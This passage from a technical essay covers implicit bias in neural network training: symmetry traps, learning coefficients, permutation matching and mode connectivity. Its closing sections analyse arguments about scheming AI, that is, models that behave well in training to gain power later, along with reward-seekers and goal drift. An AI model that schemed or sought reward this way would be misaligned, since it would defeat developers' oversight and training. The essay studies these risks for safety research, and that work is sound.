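Reordering neurons gives no conserved quantity, but it creates traps, which are sets of weights that training can't leave once it reaches them. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients from every batch and so stay identical. A neuron whose weights and bias are all zero also stays at zero, provided its activation function returns 0 for an input of 0. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient noise can pull a network into these traps even where descending the loss without noise would move it away.

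The pull comes from random multiplication. Suppose each step multiplies a neuron's distance from the trap by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average distance grows. But a typical run has as many small factors as large ones, and each pair multiplies the distance by 0.9. After 100 steps, the distance in a typical run has fallen to about 0.5% of its starting value.

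For a single parameter, the trap attracts training if the curvature of the loss there plus half the curvature of the noise strength is positive. A trap can therefore attract training even at a local maximum of the loss. Chen and colleagues give a condition for many parameters that guarantees attraction, but attraction may also occur when the condition fails.

They solve the case of a two-layer linear network with balanced layers, aligned starting weights and a particular form of noise. With step size η and noise amplitude ζ, the network never learns a component weaker than ηζ²/2. For η = 0.1 and ζ = 2, the threshold is 0.2, so a component of strength 0.1 shrinks towards zero. Cutting the step size to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.02 and lets the component grow again. It starts from a tiny value, though, and takes longer to appear the longer the network trained with large steps. If weak components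 mostly come from errors in the data, this delay improves predictions on new inputs.

Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with GELU in place of ReLU. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Larger step sizes usually left fewer distinct neurons. In another experiment with eight repeats, they cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 at different times. Networks that had spent longer at 0.1 had fewer distinct neurons and were more accurate after the cut, even though accuracy had already levelled off before it.

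The effect of batch size fits the theory less well. Smaller batches give noisier gradients and should cause more collapse, but the number of distinct neurons changed with batch size in complicated ways. The theory also gives little indication of which neurons will merge, so it predicts a simpler network but not which simple function that network will compute.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

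If gradient noise moves the weights from one solution to another, training might spend most of its time in whichever region takes up the most parameter space. This would favor networks with silent or duplicate neurons, because their weights can move in many directions without changing the outputs.

Singular learning theory, which Aladrah and colleagues credit to Watanabe, makes this idea exact for Bayesian learning. If the loss near a minimum is w², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form an interval 0.02 wide. If the loss is w⁴, the interval is 0.2 wide. More generally, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient and is unrelated to weight decay. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, and it is lower in flatter regions.

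A Bayesian learner starts with a spread of plausible parameter settings, the prior, and multiplies the weight of each setting by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L the average loss. In any region, only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss keep much weight, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives a score:

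n·L + λ·log n.

The region with the lowest score holds most of the weight. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss of 0.010 and a coefficient of 10, and a simpler one has a loss of 0.012 and a coefficient of 4:

| Examples | Score of accurate solution | Score of simpler solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 157 |
| 31,000 | 413 | 413 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 1,246 |

The simpler solution is more probable until n reaches about 31,000. The odds change abruptly, from about 6 to 1 in its favour at 30,000 examples to about 6 to 1 against it at 32,000. The score leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n. If those terms favoured the simpler solution by 5, the odds would be even at about 33,800 examples instead.

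Each parameter normally adds 1/2 to the coefficient, and each independent functional symmetry removes 1/2. The earlier ReLU network has 1,100 weights and one rescaling symmetry for each of its 100 hidden neurons, so a function that needs every neuron typically has a coefficient of 500. All such functions share the rescaling symmetries, which therefore can't help to choose among them. But a function that needs only 60 of the neurons can leave the other 40 with outgoing weights of zero and arbitrary incoming weights, so its coefficient is at most 320. To forecast which solution the network will learn, a researcher would have to know the candidate solutions, their losses and their coefficients before training, and the Bayesian calculation would have to describe gradient descent.

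### Which volume counts

Volume along a symmetry may not affect which solution training finds. In *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise*, Menon, Stromme and Vacher (2026) study noise that, like gradient noise, is weaker along symmetry directions than across them. They consider symmetries that preserve distances, such as rotations. They prove that if training starts from a symmetric distribution, the weaker noise has the same effect on the distribution as equal noise in every direction plus a pull towards smaller orbits, where the orbit of a setting is all the settings these symmetries can turn it into.

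With three weights and a loss that depends only on their distance from zero, the orbits are spheres. A sphere of radius 2 has four times the area of a sphere of radius 1. If the two have equal loss, equal noise in every direction would eventually put the weights near radius 2 four times as often as near radius 1. Without noise along the spheres, the extra pull exactly cancels this factor of four, and the two radii become equally likely. The theorem is about an idealised process. It covers the rotations that give no conservation law under gradient flow, but not rescaling, whose orbits are infinitely long.

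*Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (2025) studies orbit volume in another exactly solvable case. It combines the loss with an entropy to form a free energy, which physicists use to weigh energy against the number of available states. For a single product w = u·v, Aladrah and colleagues count only balanced settings of u and v, since finite noisy steps remove the imbalance. The volume for a given w is then proportional to 1/|w|, so a coefficient near 0.01 has 100 times the density of one near 1. This volume depends heavily on which settings training can reach, which a count of all settings would miss.

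### Does gradient descent sample by volume?

The best evidence that training finds each function with roughly its Bayesian probability comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). It compares the probability that a network trained to zero error computes a given function with the function's Bayesian probability, given zero error on the same data. Across several standard networks and datasets, it reports that the two correlate closely and that the same small group of functions dominates both. It concludes that the architecture supplies most of the bias towards simple functions, and that the optimiser makes a smaller correction.

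There are good reasons to doubt that the mechanism is sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that gradient descent would sample like a Bayesian learner if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. Symmetry alone rules out such noise, because the noise along a symmetry direction is zero. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that gradient descent with a well-chosen constant step size can approximate the Bayesian distribution, but it analyzes a run that stays around one optimum, so it doesn't explain which of several distant solutions a run would reach.

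Ziyin and colleagues add that noisy training visits some parameter settings more often than others with the same loss, however weak the noise. Much of this disagreement disappears when we compare functions instead of parameters, since settings connected by a functional symmetry compute the same function. The collapse that Chen and colleagues describe is harder to reconcile with Bayesian learning. With enough data, a Bayesian learner would learn the component of strength 0.1 in their linear network, but large noisy steps prevent the network from learning it. The learned function also depends on the optimiser. In the classification example, gradient descent and sign descent start from the same weights but classify a new input differently, so they can't both follow the same Bayesian distribution.

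Counting arguments about scheming similarly infer the probability of solutions from their number, so the size of the optimiser's correction also matters for them. Predictions can correlate closely with the actual probabilities of functions despite tenfold errors if those probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. But if volume favours one of two solutions by 6 to 1, as in the case with 30,000 examples, a tenfold error is enough to reverse the forecast.

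## Comparing trained networks after removing permutations

To check a forecast against actual training runs, we have to decide whether two runs found the same solution. Raw weights are a poor guide because the same feature may be in neuron 3 after one run and neuron 70 after another. Two networks can therefore learn the same features and still have very different weights, so researchers reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before comparing the networks.

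### Matching in four steps

Suppose networks A and B each have two inputs and three ReLU neurons. Both train on the input (1, 0) with target 4 and the input (0, 1) with target −3, and they end with these weights:

| Neuron | A, incoming | A, outgoing | B, incoming | B, outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 2) | −2 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | −2 | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) | 2 |

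Both networks fit the two examples exactly. To match them:

1. Score every pair of neurons, taking one from each network. A simple score is the dot product of all their weights, incoming and outgoing. For A's neuron 1 and B's neuron 3, it is 2·2 + 0·(−1) + 2·2 = 8.
2. Find the pairing with the highest total. Of the six possible pairings, the best matches A's neurons 1, 2 and 3 with B's neurons 3, 1 and 2, for a total of 8 + 8 + 3 = 19. The original order scores −5.
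3. Reorder B's neurons to follow this pairing, moving their outgoing weights with them. B still computes the same function, but its straight-line distance from A falls from 7 to 1.
4. Interpolate between the networks by mixing each weight in A with its partner in B, and measure the loss for a range of mixtures.

The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the average of the two networks' losses, weighted in the same proportions. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. The half-and-half mixture of A and B without the reordering outputs 0.75 and −0.75 on the training inputs, for an average loss of 3.9. After the reordering, every mixture has zero loss.

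We can also pair neurons by their activations, the values they output on a set of inputs. On the two training inputs, A's neuron 1 and B's neuron 3 both output 2 and 0. The outputs of the other pairs also match, so this method gives the same pairing.

Deeper networks are harder to match by weights, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, prove that finding the best overall pairing is NP-hard. Their algorithm improves the pairing one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. It takes about three seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They also searched for the ordering that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the two networks, which worked slightly better but was far slower.

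Reordering neurons does not remove the rescaling symmetry. If B's neuron 3 had incoming weights (4, −2) and outgoing weight 1, B would compute the same function, but the midpoint with A would return 4.5 on (1, 0) instead of 4. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues set this symmetry aside in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), on the grounds that training tends to balance the weights. As earlier sections showed, this balancing depends on the step size, the gradient noise and the weight decay, so rescaling alone could cause a barrier between two runs with very different imbalances.

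### The single-basin conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by gradient descent in a wide enough network would have no barriers between them after suitable reordering. These solutions would then all lie in one basin, a connected region of low loss.

Trying every ordering of the neurons is impractical, since even 16 neurons have about 2 × 10¹³ orderings. Entezari and colleagues instead compared the barriers between independent runs with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single run, which satisfy the conjecture by construction. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers were similar. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the barriers could also look similar if the solutions fell into several groups that no reordering connects.

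Before reordering, the barrier first rose and then fell as networks got wider, peaking near the width needed to fit the training data. Adding layers made it much larger. Two ResNet-18 networks that each misread under 1% of new handwritten digits had a barrier of 0.89 in error rate, so a network with weights halfway between theirs did little better than guessing. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* derives a similar dependence on width for the barrier that remains after reordering in two-layer ReLU networks.

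Ainsworth and colleagues provided more direct evidence. Reordering the neurons eliminated the barrier between fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, and between wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it removed 67% of the barrier. The method failed for narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks trained on handwritten digits, and some learning rates. A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable ordering exists, so the conjecture is almost impossible to refute for a wide network.

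Matching networks in pairs also does not show that they all share a basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the earlier experiments only found a suitable ordering for each pair. A single basin would require one ordering of each network that connects it to all the others at once. The paper gives some early evidence that this may be possible, since barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider.

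In a linear network with square, invertible weight matrices, each matrix's determinant can't change sign along a path of solutions, so the solutions form separate pieces. Swapping two neurons reverses this sign. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to prove that reordering neurons can bring any two solutions into the same piece, though the path between them may have to curve.

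### Identical functions with a barrier

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two small networks by hand that no reordering of neurons can connect. The inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to detect cases where x1 is negative and x2 is positive. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons. One network handles x2 in its first layer and x1 in its second, while the other does the reverse.

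Both networks return −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x2), so they agree on every input. If we average them in their original order, the first-layer weights cancel to zero. If we swap the first-layer neurons of one network before averaging, the averaged network's output depends only on x2 − x1. This difference is 0.2 for both (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5), so the averaged network gives them the same output, although the right answer is yes for the first and no for the second.

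A barrier that remains after reordering therefore doesn't prove that two networks behave differently. The example shows that connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, which only concerns solutions that training is likely to find.

### Rotations in transformers

Comparing transformers requires accounting for rotations as well as neuron order, because rotating the residual stream also leaves the function unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tests this in five small transformers trained on nested brackets from different random starts. Without rotation, one network's activations predicted another's less accurately than the average activation did. After the best rotation, they accounted for 96.5% to 98.7% of the variance, and the rotations looked random.

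Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, added rotation to the matching procedure. They first find the rotation that brings the two sets of residual-stream weights closest together. They then pair the attention heads by comparing the products of their query and key matrices and of their value and output matrices, since inserting a matrix and its inverse inside a head doesn't change these products. After pairing the feed-forward neurons, they refine the alignment by gradient descent on the loss near the midpoint. They measured these barriers:

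| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights, with rotation | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned alignment uses training data but changes neither network's function, so it can't lower a barrier by retraining one of them. The refinement mainly adjusted the rotation and left the pairings of heads and neurons almost unchanged.

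*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) transforms both networks instead of fitting one to the other. It reports near-zero barriers between language models with 160 million parameters, and small barriers between models with billions. With ViT-L, a large vision transformer, accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69% everywhere on the line between the two networks.

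Tran and colleagues used a different matching method and got less consistent results. They reliably found linear connectivity in encoder-only transformers, which read a whole text at once, but sometimes failed to find it in large decoder-only models, which generate text word by word. They could not tell whether the connection was missing or their method had failed to find it.

### Networks built with fewer symmetries

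Aligning networks after training shows that symmetry can hide a connection between them. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tested symmetry's causal role more directly by removing it before training.

The main design fixes some of each neuron's weights at random values, in a pattern that no other neuron in the layer shares. Two neurons then can't be swapped, because swapping them would change the fixed weights. Every run uses the same fixed weights but starts the trainable ones at different random values. A second design leaves all the weights trainable and removes the permutation symmetry by replacing the usual nonlinear function with one that mixes the neurons in a fixed random way.

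| Midpoint barrier | Ordinary | Ordinary, reordered | Mixed nonlinearity | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The networks with fixed weights had the lowest barriers without any alignment, which is good evidence that interchangeable neurons cause much of the barrier between ordinary networks. But removing the symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed nonlinearity removes it too and still leaves large barriers. Lim and colleagues also found that the fixed weights had to be much larger than ordinary ones to work well, and large fixed weights affect training in other ways. For example, these networks can take longer to train and tend to overfit less.

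Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that removing a symmetry from the architecture may not be enough, because neurons can remain interchangeable on the data. Suppose one neuron can't use the input x1, another can't use x2, and the two inputs are always equal in the training set. Either neuron can compute 3·x1 with a single weight of 3, so nothing favours one over the other. If x2 is always a tenth of x1 instead, the neuron that has to use x2 needs a weight of 30. Training that favours small weights will then tend to give this feature to the neuron that can use x1 in every run.

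When the architecture and data together make some neurons better suited to a feature than others, separate runs assign features to neurons consistently, and averaging their weights makes sense. These experiments are about where a network stores its features, and they don't show that removing the symmetry changes which function training finds.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

A LessWrong post titled *Git Re-Basin* suggests that independently trained networks might compute the same function and differ only in the order of their weights. Zero barriers don't support this conclusion, as the three-neuron networks A and B show. After matching, every mixture of A and B fits the training data, but on the new input (1, 1), A returns 0 and B returns −2.

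Measuring the barrier on the new input wouldn't reveal the difference either. If the correct output there is 0, the losses of A, the midpoint and B are 0, 0.5 and 2. A barrier appears only when a mixture does worse than expected from its two ends. Here the behaviour changes gradually from A to B, and the midpoint's loss is below the average of theirs, so there is no barrier.

Ainsworth and colleagues saw something similar in larger networks. They trained one ResNet mostly on the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and another mostly on the last 50. After reordering, a mixture of the two had a lower loss on the combined data than either network.

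Language models are a clearer example of networks that have nearly equal scores but behave differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples similar to the fine-tuning data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

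The copies all began with the same pretrained weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that they differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the random batches used in fine-tuning. Some learned to use sentence structure, while others mostly checked whether the two sentences contained the same words.

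### When a barrier reflects a real difference

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that loss barriers can separate models with different generalisation strategies. They examined models fine-tuned on three language tasks, including the one McCoy and colleagues used. The models formed clusters, with low loss on the lines between members of a cluster and large barriers between clusters. The clusters generalised differently on diagnostic tests. Grouping the 100 BERT copies by barriers gave almost the same division as grouping them by accuracy on sentences with rearranged words.

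Neuron order probably does not explain these barriers, because the models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The clusters are therefore better evidence of a real difference than a barrier between two networks with unrelated random initializations would be.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, that two models use different mechanisms if they lack linear connectivity. They call mechanisms similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' predictions unchanged. For example, two image classifiers might both ignore the background. Their claim can't hold for arbitrary weights, since the hand-built networks that no reordering connects agree on every input. It is more plausible for the solutions that training finds.

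Lubana and colleagues also show that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model relying on a misleading cue that the developer wanted to remove. They propose a fine-tuning method that uses connectivity to change the mechanism deliberately. Here, a barrier helps a developer check whether fine-tuning has changed how a model makes its predictions.

### How behaviour varies across seeds

Some of the variation between runs is noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was not test-set noise. Such noise is much too small to explain the range from 0% to 66.2% in McCoy and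 colleagues' experiment.

Real variation can form two clusters instead of a bell curve around the average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Near that size, some random seeds produce models with the ability and others produce models without it. If six runs in ten score 90% and the rest score 10%, the average is 58%, but no run scores close to that. In such cases, a forecaster should predict the probability of each outcome instead of the average score.

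*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia language models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. An ability appears abruptly during training when the model learns the attention patterns the task needs. This suggests that developers could watch for those patterns during training, although doing so wouldn't let them predict before training which seeds will succeed.

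### Whether matching can forecast a difference

Matching removes differences between runs that come only from the order of their neurons. As Bürgin and colleagues note, standard random initialization makes every order equally likely, and reordering the starting weights reorders the trained ones in the same way. Without knowing the starting weights, then, no one can predict which neuron will learn a given feature, but this doesn't matter for predicting the network's behaviour, because every ordering computes the same function.

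For the same reason, neuron order can't explain why one BERT copy handles swapped sentences and another doesn't. Juneja and colleagues' barriers track this difference, but the researchers measured them between finished models, which a developer could test directly on swapped sentences.

Lim and colleagues came closer to a prediction by training a second network to estimate an image classifier's accuracy from its weights. They used 10,000 ordinary classifiers and 10,000 with some weights fixed. A simple network that read the weights as one long list explained 33% of the variation in accuracy among the ordinary classifiers and 59% among those with fixed weights. A method that ignored the order of the neurons explained about 98% in both cases. Removing the effect of neuron order therefore makes accuracy much easier to estimate from the weights. But the weights were taken after training, and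 networks with the same average accuracy can still differ in the way McCoy and colleagues found.

A better test would use checkpoints saved early in fine-tuning. If an early checkpoint has a low barrier to one cluster of finished models and a high barrier to the other, a researcher could predict which strategy the run will end up with. That prediction would be useful only if it beat testing the checkpoint itself on a few swapped sentences.

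## What a prediction about dispositions needs beyond symmetry

Testing an early checkpoint works only if the model's disposition shows up in the test. Safety researchers worry most about a disposition that a capable model would have reason to hide. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. He puts the chance of this outcome at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

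Hubinger (2022) points out in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a schemer and a model that shares its developers' aims can behave identically throughout training. In that case, only the implicit bias of training can determine which one training produces. Arguments about scheming are therefore largely arguments about implicit bias, and they rest on different assumptions about what that bias is.

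### The path that training takes

Training is path-dependent if the final model's behaviour is sensitive to the details of training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) explains why this matters for safety. If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training is likely to remain valid, but two labs with slightly different procedures may get very different models. If it is low, similar runs produce similar models, but late changes can invalidate an early check. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but argued that scheming was the likely default in both cases.

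His argument for the high case assumes that gradient descent follows the path with the largest gain at each step, and that what a model learns early tends to persist. Early in training, the model picks up rough goals that only partly match the objective, such as collecting anything that looks like a gold coin. Its knowledge of the world also grows, until it knows more about what training rewards than its rough goals reflect. Training can put this knowledge to use in three ways:

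- It can correct the rough goals one error at a time, which takes many steps with diminishing returns.
- It can make the model pursue whatever its developers want. The model then needs an exact rule for identifying what that is. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple rule for finding its mother, but the rule sometimes picks out a human.
- It can extend a rough goal into the indefinite future. The model's existing planning ability then does the rest, since scoring well now protects the model and lets it collect more coins later.

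Hubinger considers the third change the shortest path to a high score. Carlsmith objects that gradient descent can't jump to a distant solution, however good it is. Each small change has to raise the reward, and caring about coins for slightly longer may not raise it. He doesn't rule out a gradual route in a network with so many parameters. He also notes that training has already pushed the model towards the intended goal. If the model collects round gold objects, it may be closer to the goal of collecting gold coins than to the goal of collecting round gold objects for ever.

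A long-term goal could also appear by accident and motivate scheming later. This version of the argument doesn't require a gradual route, but anyone making it has to explain why training would produce such a goal. Developers can also penalise power-seeking before the model understands its situation.

To settle this dispute, we would need to know how fast each candidate grows, which conserved quantities can help us work out. In the diagonal network from the regression section, let the first input measure how well an action follows the developers' intent and the second how much it pleases the grader. The two always agree in training, so the only training input is (1, 1), with target 2. Suppose the first input's weights u and v start at 1 and the second's at 0.1, so the network initially returns 0 on every input. During training, both u's grow by the same factor and both v's shrink by the same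 factor, so the first coefficient stays 100 times as large as the second. The coefficients end at (1.98, 0.02), and the network responds almost entirely to intent. If we swap the starting sizes, they end at (0.02, 1.98), and the network responds almost entirely to what pleases the grader.

In this network, the starting values of the conserved quantities u·v determine the disposition. Weight decay wouldn't change the ratio of 100 to 1, because it shrinks both pairs of weights equally, but sign descent would end at about (1.72, 0.28). We can make the forecast because we know which weights respond to intent and which to the grader, but a language model's starting weights aren't labeled this way.

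### Simplicity and speed

If path dependence is low, we can compare finished models and ignore how training reached them. Hubinger assumes that training favors algorithms with a short description. All the candidate models need the same knowledge and planning ability, so he compares how long a description their goals need. A model that shares its developers' aims must encode those aims, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have any simple long-term goal. The schemer's advantage therefore grows with the complexity of the training objective.

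A bias towards fast algorithms makes training less likely to produce schemers, because they have to reason from their own goal to the conclusion that they should behave well. Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on this bias. In the experiments he cites, the smallest networks that fit the data perfectly gave the worst predictions on new data, so a strong preference for little computation may make models less useful.

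Carlsmith separates two ways in which simplicity could matter. It could free up parameters for other work and so raise the reward, or training could favour it even at equal reward. He then estimates how many parameters a schemer would save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes a million parameters, so a goal that avoids one concept saves at most 0.0001% of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer must understand honesty to imitate it. The real saving comes from selecting a concept the model already has as the goal, which Carlsmith puts at perhaps 50 parameters.

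To illustrate the slowdown from scheming, he imagines a network that can perform 10,000 steps in sequence and uses ten of them, or 0.1% of its computation, to decide to behave well. He guesses that this slowdown outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but adds that either could be too small to affect training.

These percentages have no common unit. If training behaved like the Bayesian learner in the section on weight decay, the score n·L + λ·log n would let us compare them. A million fewer parameters would lower the learning coefficient λ by at most 500,000. With 10¹² training examples, a reduction of 500,000 is worth as much as lowering the average loss by 0.000014, so the schemer's extra reasoning would have to raise the loss by more than that to outweigh the advantage.

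Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares schemers with reward-seekers, models that seek reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Both can score near the maximum with a single simple goal. But a schemer also needs a mechanism to stop seeking reward when that no longer serves its long-term goal. Training never uses this mechanism, so weight decay may shrink it. With weight decay of 0.01, for example, weights that receive no gradient shrink by 95% by t = 300. This favours reward-seekers over schemers only if the unused mechanism has its own weights, and a schemer might instead reuse its general planning ability.

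### Counting possible schemers

The counting argument starts from the observation that almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, while other high-scoring models need fairly specific goals. On this argument, possible schemers outnumber other possible high-scoring models, so training will probably produce a schemer. This conclusion assumes that training is equally likely to select any high-scoring model.

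Carlsmith presents this argument but doesn't rely on it. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a man who prefers Mexican food may still go to the Mexican restaurant. Similarly, if schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, but each training step could halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps would overcome the difference. He gives more weight to a vaguer version, in which scheming should be taken seriously because many routes lead to it, unless there is a good reason to expect otherwise.

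Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They consider a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are about 10^430,000,000 ways to assign answers to all the possible problems, and nearly all those that fit the examples are wrong almost everywhere else, yet such networks learn to add. Training can also reach bad solutions. In another experiment they describe, researchers deliberately trained networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though the bad solutions were often close by in parameter space.

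Belrose and Pope conclude that treating all the possibilities as equally likely is a mistake, and they extend this criticism to Carlsmith's vaguer version. They also doubt that networks have a separate slot for a goal. In their view, a goal is a way of describing learned behaviour, so it makes no sense to count the goals that could fill the slot. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

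The addition example counts functions, but some replies in the essay's comments defend counting parameter settings instead, because training moves through settings. Simple functions usually correspond to many more settings, so this count can predict that networks generalise. According to another reply, counting and simplicity are then the same argument, because a short specification leaves more of the network free to vary.

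The addition example is a strong objection to arguments that count functions, but it doesn't show that training disfavours schemers. A schemer isn't overfitted in the usual sense, since it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. Belrose and Pope need a bias against schemers in particular to reach their low estimate. They suggest two biases, one towards shallow computation and one towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. Both are plausible for small networks, but it's an open question how much they constrain a large model that reasons at length before it acts.

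*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. If an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle and a random line is drawn across the circle, the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on what "random" means. Networks have the same problem. A coefficient that is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1 falls within 0.1 of zero 10% of the time. If the coefficient is instead a product a·b, with a and b each spread evenly over that range, it falls within 0.1 of zero 33% of the time.

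Symmetry analysis can identify which pairs (a, b) give the same coefficient, but not how likely training is to reach each pair. That depends on the starting distribution and the training procedure.

### Dispositions and the training loss

Functional symmetries preserve behaviour, so a schemer is still a schemer after we rescale its neurons. A conserved quantity therefore can't distinguish a schemer from an honest model once training is over, though it can affect which disposition training reaches, as in the example with intent and the grader.

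Loss symmetries are more directly relevant, because they can change a disposition. Replacing a schemer's goal with another would be an example, since a schemer behaves well in training for the same reason whether it wants coins or stamps. Hubinger infers that gradient descent would stop changing the goal, except through regularisation such as weight decay. Carlsmith draws almost the opposite conclusion, that the goal might "float around" once it no longer affects the score. Such drift would be a problem for a schemer that behaves well in order to protect its goal.

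The two-weight model from the first section shows both possibilities. Training from (3, 0) on the input (1, 2) leads to an output of 3.4 on the new input (1, 0), and without weight decay the output stays there. With weight decay of 0.01, it falls to about 1.9 by t = 100 and 1.1 by t = 300. The output on the training input is 4.99 at both times, so the training loss barely reflects the change. Decay moves the weights towards the smallest solution, so a forecaster who knew the strength of the decay could predict the drift.

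For a language model, the forecaster would first have to find the directions that preserve the loss and then work out which of them change the disposition. The automated search from the section on listing symmetries could help find these directions, but it has only worked on a small scale. The symmetry may also be inexact. Carlsmith suggests that a model's goals could be so entangled with its skills that training keeps changing both.

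### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers usually begin safety training with a model that has learned from a large amount of text. Carlsmith notes that such a model may be close to understanding its own situation, which leaves little time to correct its goals before it could start scheming. The formulas in earlier sections mostly assume small or random starting weights, but safety training starts from weights that already produce complex behaviour.

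Low-rank adapters are a simple way to study this case. The layer uses W + B·A, where W is the frozen pretrained matrix and B and A are thin trainable matrices. (The section on conserved quantities used the letters A and B the other way round.) B usually starts at zero and A at random values, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. Gradient flow keeps BᵀB − AAᵀ constant. Because B starts at zero, the constant is −AAᵀ, computed from the initial A. A developer can choose it by changing the size of the initial A, which doesn't affect the model's initial behaviour.

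Suppose the pretrained model has weights (3, 0), so it returns 3 on the input (1, 0). We fine-tune it on the input (1, 2) with target 5, using an adapter in which B is a single number and A has two entries. The final output on (1, 0) depends on both the size and the direction of A at the start:

| Starting size of A | BᵀB − AAᵀ | Output if A starts along (1, 0) | Output if A starts along (0, 1) |
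|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.48 | 3.36 |
| 1 | −1 | 4.12 | 3.10 |
| 10 | −100 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

When A is small, it turns towards the training input, and both runs end near 3.4, where training all the weights directly would end. When A is large, it hardly turns, and what else changes depends on its random starting direction. The conserved value helps predict how much the runs will differ, but predicting the outputs themselves also requires the pretrained weights and the starting direction. Someone who guessed that fine-tuning changes nothing would be right about the bottom right cell.

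A developer could test this on a language model by running the same safety training with several sizes of A and several random starts, then measuring how much the resulting dispositions vary. A larger A also makes the model learn faster, so the developer should compare runs at equal training loss instead of equal numbers of steps. Developers often train adapters with Adam, which breaks the conservation law, so the first test should use plain gradient descent with small steps. A higher-rank adapter has more random directions, which may partly average out.

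### Data that change with the model

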